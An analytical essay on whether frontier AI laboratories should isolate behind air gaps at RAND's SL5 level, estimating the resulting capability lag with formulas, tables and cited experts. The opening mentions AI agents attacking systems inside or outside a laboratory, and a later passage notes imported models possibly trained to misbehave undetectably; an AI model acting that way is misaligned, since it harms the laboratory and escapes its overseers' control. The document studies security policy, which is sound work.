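The pauses are better evidence that companies will accept an interruption of several weeks when they see a serious security problem. An agent behind an air gap would find it much harder to reach an outside organization, so an isolated laboratory might have fewer such incidents and fewer pauses. The laboratory could still have to stop work if an agent attacked systems inside the boundary.

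### Why the experts disagree

The SL5 draft recommends that laboratories prepare now, even if they never activate SL5. Its best argument is that secure buildings and new chips take years, so a laboratory can't create them in time once a threat appears. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, without a change of course, AI research will probably become automated before any laboratory reaches SL5. Thiergart adds that sabotage is a danger as well as theft. If two countries were close to automating AI research, covert sabotage could make one of them lose the race, even if the other had no need to steal its model.

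RAND's researchers argue that the right amount of security depends on what a secret is worth and who wants it, and they do not recommend a single level for every laboratory. The 20 experts that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be costly, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. Their agreement is useful evidence that the costs are substantial, but only one of the 20 was listed as an expert in AI research. Most came from security, so they probably knew more about the protections than about how a research team would work under them.

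AI companies do not share one position on isolation. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but the draft states that this does not mean they endorse all of it. A company's best reason to resist full isolation is that it would lose customers and staff to any competitor that stayed connected. This argument is weaker if every leading company has to isolate at the same time, although laboratories in other countries might not follow.

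Thiergart also criticized government-style secrecy in 2025, saying that US clearances were too slow for the AI industry and that the extreme compartments typical of secret government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs". She wanted to adapt government methods where possible and invent new ones elsewhere. A laboratory could meet her objection to compartments by building a strong outer boundary and letting everyone inside it talk freely, as Oppenheimer's scientists did at Los Alamos. But Klaus Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union from inside Los Alamos, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard compartments as the main defense against employees who secretly work for another state.

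## How large a capability gap would the slowdown produce?

No frontier AI company has worked in full isolation, so nobody has been able to measure how much isolation slows research. The published estimates are examples, forecasts or personal judgements, and most contain no percentage.

### Published estimates

The best-known figure for the slowdown, 10 percent, is an illustration from the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness* (2024). In it, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that AI companies need enough security to stop Chinese spies. He proposes air-gapped data centers, extreme vetting and secure rooms for all research staff. To answer the objection that this would slow American companies too much, he supposes that it slows them by 10 percent and argues that the country would still be better off. He does not say where the 10 percent comes from.

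In *Implications of the AI Security Gap* (2025), a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research expects security strong enough to stop a state attacker to slow research "a lot", but gives no number. The slowdown would come partly from approval delays and limits on sharing data and ideas. Researchers also could not freely use the newest model to speed up their own work, which would matter more as models became better at research. The author suspects that safety research would suffer most, because much of it consists of probing the most capable model available, and giving many people that access would create a large security risk. The author still thinks companies should accept the slowdown.

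The most pessimistic judgement comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people generally understood the previous version to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached certain capabilities. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, "potentially for years", or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. His view deserves some weight because he had watched the company try to plan for this. But he was speaking for himself, and he was defending a change that removed the requirement.

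Official documents are vaguer. In the new policy, Anthropic warns that if careful developers slowed down alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now recommends RAND's Security Level 4, one below SL5, to the whole industry, because the company might fall behind if it adopted such measures alone. Anthropic evidently expects a slowdown large enough to matter commercially, but it is unclear how large. Aschenbrenner describes a 2024 framework with security levels from 0 to 4, on which Google DeepMind placed itself at 0, but he reports no estimate of how much these levels would slow development.

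Dean (2025) wrote *Security Forecast* to support *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid AI progress. He guesses that, by December 2027, sabotage between China and the United States would slow the leading Chinese project by 40 percent and the leading American project by 5 percent. He gives no percentage for the slowdown from a project's own security measures, only a duration. He expects a top-priority government effort to need about 12 months to raise the protection of model weights from security level 3 to security level 5 (SL5). In a poll he cites from a November 2024 security workshop, 15 of 27 people doubted that even a government spending over $100 billion could bring a whole frontier project to SL5 in less than six months.

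### A formula for the lag

Dean and Karnofsky are mostly concerned with how long it takes to get behind the air gap, whereas Aschenbrenner's 10 percent is about speed once a laboratory is there. A simple formula can include both:

capability lag = d + a × s × T

Here *d* is the one-time loss, in months of progress, while the laboratory moves inside, and *T* is the number of months it has worked there since. The loss of researcher output is *s*, and the share of AI progress that depends on that output is *a*. The effective slowdown is *a* × *s*.

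Suppose the move delays the laboratory by three months, researchers then produce a fifth less, and half of progress depends on their work. Progress then slows by 10 percent. After 24 months in isolation, the laboratory has lost another 2.4 months, so it is 5.4 months behind where it would have been.

Two trends help convert months of delay into a capability gap. The first is in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Epoch AI, the research organization that produces the index, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The second is in the length of tasks that models can complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* that this length doubles roughly every four months.

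| Effective slowdown | One way to get it | Lag after 24 months | Gap on Epoch's index | Tasks shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Researchers lose 20% of output; half of progress depends on them | 5.4 months | about 6 points | about 2.5 |
| 25% | Researchers lose 50%; half depends on them | 9 months | 10.5 points | about 4.8 |
| 50% | Researchers lose 62.5%; four fifths depends on them | 15 months | 17.5 points | about 13 |

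If the laboratory's best model could otherwise have completed 16-hour tasks, it would complete tasks of about six hours in the first case and just over one hour in the third.

The three slowdowns and the three-month move are assumptions. The weapons laboratories' records don't contain a figure for *s* or *a*. Three months may be optimistic, since Los Alamos took more than four months to announce a single finished model on its classified network. But an AI company could keep working normally while it built the secure rooms, and lose only the time its researchers spent moving.

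The result is very sensitive to *d*. If Karnofsky is right that a company would have to pause for a year, a slowdown of only 10 percent afterward would still leave it 14.4 months behind, almost as far as in the last row of the table. He and Aschenbrenner may therefore disagree less about how slow work would be inside than about how ready a company could be when it moved. Aschenbrenner expects a sudden crackdown to set research back much more than gradual tightening would.

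Catching up would also take longer than the lag suggests. A laboratory running at three quarters of its normal speed takes 12 months to do nine months of work. If it left isolation after two years, it would return to its normal speed but still be nine months behind.

### Do researchers or computers limit progress?

Nobody knows *a* precisely, because AI progress requires both people with ideas and computers to test them on. Aschenbrenner thinks better algorithms contribute about as much to progress as larger computers do. If an isolated company could keep buying chips at the same rate, half of its progress would continue unaffected, and *a* would be about 0.5. It could be lower because developing algorithms also takes computing power for experiments, or higher because people have to get each larger cluster working.

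Another approach is to ask researchers what slows their work. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which AI researchers each chose one of their own capabilities projects that had lasted at least a month. They estimated how much faster the project would have gone with abundant cognitive labor and identified what would have prevented a further speedup. They also estimated how quickly the whole field would make 3, 10 or 30 years' worth of progress under the same conditions.

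An answer to the first question gives a rough value for *a*. If unlimited labor would have made a 12-month project four times as fast, three months went to something other than labor, such as waiting for experiments to run. The other nine depended on people, so *a* is 0.75. If the project would only have gone twice as fast, *a* is 0.5. This calculation works only if the labor and the rest of the project happen one after the other. It also relies on researchers' guesses about a situation none of them has experienced.

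The slowdown also depends on how well computing power and researchers can substitute for each other. Suppose a laboratory has 20 percent more researcher output than its computers can use. It could lose 10 percent of that output without slowing, since the computers would stay busy. If it lost half, it would have only 60 percent of what the computers could use, and progress would slow by 40 percent. Here *a* is zero for small losses and large for big ones, so no single value fits both. If a laboratory could instead use extra computing power to try many ideas at random, losing researchers would slow it less.

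A model economists often use lies between these extremes. It raises researcher output and computing power each to an exponent, then multiplies the results. With both exponents set at one half, halving researcher output slows progress by 29 percent, close to the 25 percent the simple linear formula gives. Losing 90 percent of it slows progress by 68 percent, compared with 45 percent in the linear formula. The linear formula is therefore reasonable for moderate losses but too optimistic for severe ones.

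It may also matter whether a laboratory loses researchers or its researchers work more slowly. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number usually less than doubles their output. If their combined output grows only with the square root of their number, losing half of the staff would slow progress by 16 percent in this model, while halving everyone's speed would slow it by 29 percent. A slow approval process could then slow progress more than a citizenship rule that removed the same number of working hours, unless the rule excluded the best researchers.

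The formula also assumes that the laboratory keeps all its computing power, which a company that gives up online customers may not be able to afford. If the company had 30 percent less to spend on computers, and the other half of its progress depended on them, it would lose another 15 percent of its speed, turning a 10 percent slowdown into 25 percent.

AI workers make *a* even harder to estimate. In Dean's scenario, AI systems speed up AI research 25-fold by August 2027 and a thousandfold by December. Computing power could hardly grow that fast in four months, so the forecast implies that the limit on progress is the amount of thinking done by people or machines, which would put *a* close to 1. Someone who expects experiments to remain the bottleneck would choose a much lower value and would also doubt the thousandfold speedup.

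### What if progress compounds?

One objection to the formula is that better models help build the next ones, so a small delay could grow into a large one. Suppose an open laboratory makes 12 months of ordinary progress and then has a model that doubles its research speed. After 27 months, it has made 42 months' worth of ordinary progress. An isolated laboratory that spends three months moving and then works 25 percent more slowly gets the same model after 19 months, and after 27 months it has made only 24 months' worth. The gap is 18 months' worth of ordinary progress, twice what it would have been without the doubling.

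But the open laboratory passed the 24-month mark in month 18, so the isolated one is still nine months behind on the calendar, as the formula predicts. The formula holds whenever isolation slows the laboratory by the same fraction at every stage. If progress accelerates through compounding, each month of lag means a larger capability gap, and converting lag at 14 points a year will underestimate that gap.

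The fraction *s* may change, however. If isolation restricts how researchers use AI workers, *s* will rise as those workers take over more of the research. It could also fall as staff get used to the rules and improve the tools available inside.

### Borrowing from outside

An isolated laboratory can still read published papers. If a third of its progress came from published work, and importing that work caused a two-month delay but no other loss, a 25 percent slowdown in the remaining two thirds would leave the laboratory about 7.7 months behind after two years instead of nine. The benefit is probably smaller in practice. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances and that academic research contributed surprisingly little.

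Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may be a more useful comparison. In May 2026 Epoch reported that they were about four months behind the frontier. With a 10 percent slowdown, a laboratory's own best model would be worse than one it could get for free after ten months in isolation. With a 25 percent slowdown, this would happen after four months.

The laboratory could then import the open-weight model and build on it. If importing the model took as long as installing o3 at Los Alamos did, the laboratory would never have to be much more than eight months behind. The lags of nine and 15 months in the table would be overestimates for a laboratory willing to do this. It might not be willing, because someone could have trained the model to misbehave in ways that no screening would reveal. Even if it were willing, RAND's limits on outside software at SL5 might rule out the import.

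The four-month gap could also widen if the leading companies isolated themselves. Developers can train a model on the answers of a better one, and according to AI Frontiers, OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with one of OpenAI's models. Other developers couldn't do this with a frontier model that nobody outside the company could use.

### What if every rival isolates?

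If all the leading laboratories accepted the same slowdown, every new model would arrive later, but no laboratory would fall behind the others. Aschenbrenner therefore calls security a "tragedy of the commons", in which each laboratory avoids a slowdown that all of them would be better off accepting.

Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, draws a similar distinction for slowing down in general. A developer that slows down alone can do so only until it has used up its lead, a limit that doesn't apply when developers slow down together. He thinks regulation is more likely to get companies within one country to slow down together than diplomacy is to get countries to do so, though he is fairly pessimistic even about regulation. Karnofsky doubts that the problem is coordination, arguing in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*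 (2025) that too many of those involved want to race.

A national rule would solve only part of the problem. In Dean's scenario, China is about six months behind the United States before it steals an American model. If every American company isolated and Chinese companies did not, a 10 percent slowdown would cut that lead to about two and a half weeks in two years. A 25 percent slowdown would put the American companies three months behind. These figures assume that the Chinese companies would keep their pace, which they might not if they had been learning from American models.

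### Is a slow lead better than a stolen one?

Aschenbrenner replies that an open laboratory could lose its whole lead to theft. He argues that America would do better to work at 90 percent of its speed and keep the advantage than to have everything stolen. This is right if theft is certain and complete, and if isolation prevents it. Otherwise, the answer depends on how likely theft is and how large a lead is at stake.

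Suppose a laboratory that neither isolates nor suffers a theft will be *G* months ahead of its main rival in two years, and that a theft would erase the whole lead. If the probability of theft is *p*, an open laboratory's expected lead is (1 − *p*) × *G*. An isolated laboratory's lead is *G* minus the capability lag from isolation, assuming for now that nobody can steal from it. Isolation preserves more of the lead when *p* is greater than the lag divided by *G*.

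| Lead at stake | Isolation costs 5.4 months | Isolation costs 9 months | Isolation costs 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Worthwhile if theft is over 90% likely | Never | Never |
| 12 months | Over 45% | Over 75% | Never |
| 24 months | Over 23% | Over 38% | Over 63% |

Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of the lead. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, which would make isolation worthwhile even if the risk of theft were fairly modest. With the six-month lead in Dean's scenario, isolation could be worthwhile only if it caused the mildest slowdown.

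The probability of theft is just as uncertain. In the workshop poll, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would most likely steal the weights of a frontier model from an American company before 2030. That 78 percent is the share of people who agreed, not the probability of theft. Theft from some company by 2030 is also more likely than theft from a particular company within two years, and people who attend a security workshop may worry about theft more than most.

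Isolation also does not reduce the risk to zero. In a later poll, ten people gave an average probability of 51 percent that a US government project with 200 top AI researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the project tried to avoid this. If an isolated laboratory still had a 20 percent chance of losing everything, a nine-month lag on a 24-month lead would be worth accepting only if the risk without isolation was above 50 percent, rather than above 38 percent.

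Theft may also erase only part of the lead, or erase it only temporarily. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 report, accepted that newer models reduce the value of stolen weights in a competition between countries, though he thought a thief might still gain years. A rival that stole a chatbot would have to steal again to keep up, but it could use a stolen model capable of AI research to build the next one. Aschenbrenner worries most about this second kind of theft.

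The risk of sabotage strengthens the case for isolation somewhat. Dean guesses that the American project will lose 5 percent of its speed to sabotage in late 2027. If isolation slowed an open laboratory by 10 percent but prevented a loss of that size, the net slowdown would be about 5 percent. But in the same forecast, the Chinese project loses 40 percent of its speed to sabotage despite its air gap.

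Nevo was most concerned that someone would use a stolen model to do something terrible. It would not reassure him that the company had a better model a few months later, so comparing months of lead is the wrong test for that danger.

A laboratory could also reduce the lag by isolating later. With a 25 percent slowdown, isolating for only the last six months of the two years would leave it 4.5 months behind instead of nine. This makes sense for weights, which are most valuable when the model is most capable. But Aschenbrenner thinks the methods need protection years before the weights do, because companies are already inventing the techniques that later models will use. Waiting would leave those methods exposed for about a year and a half.
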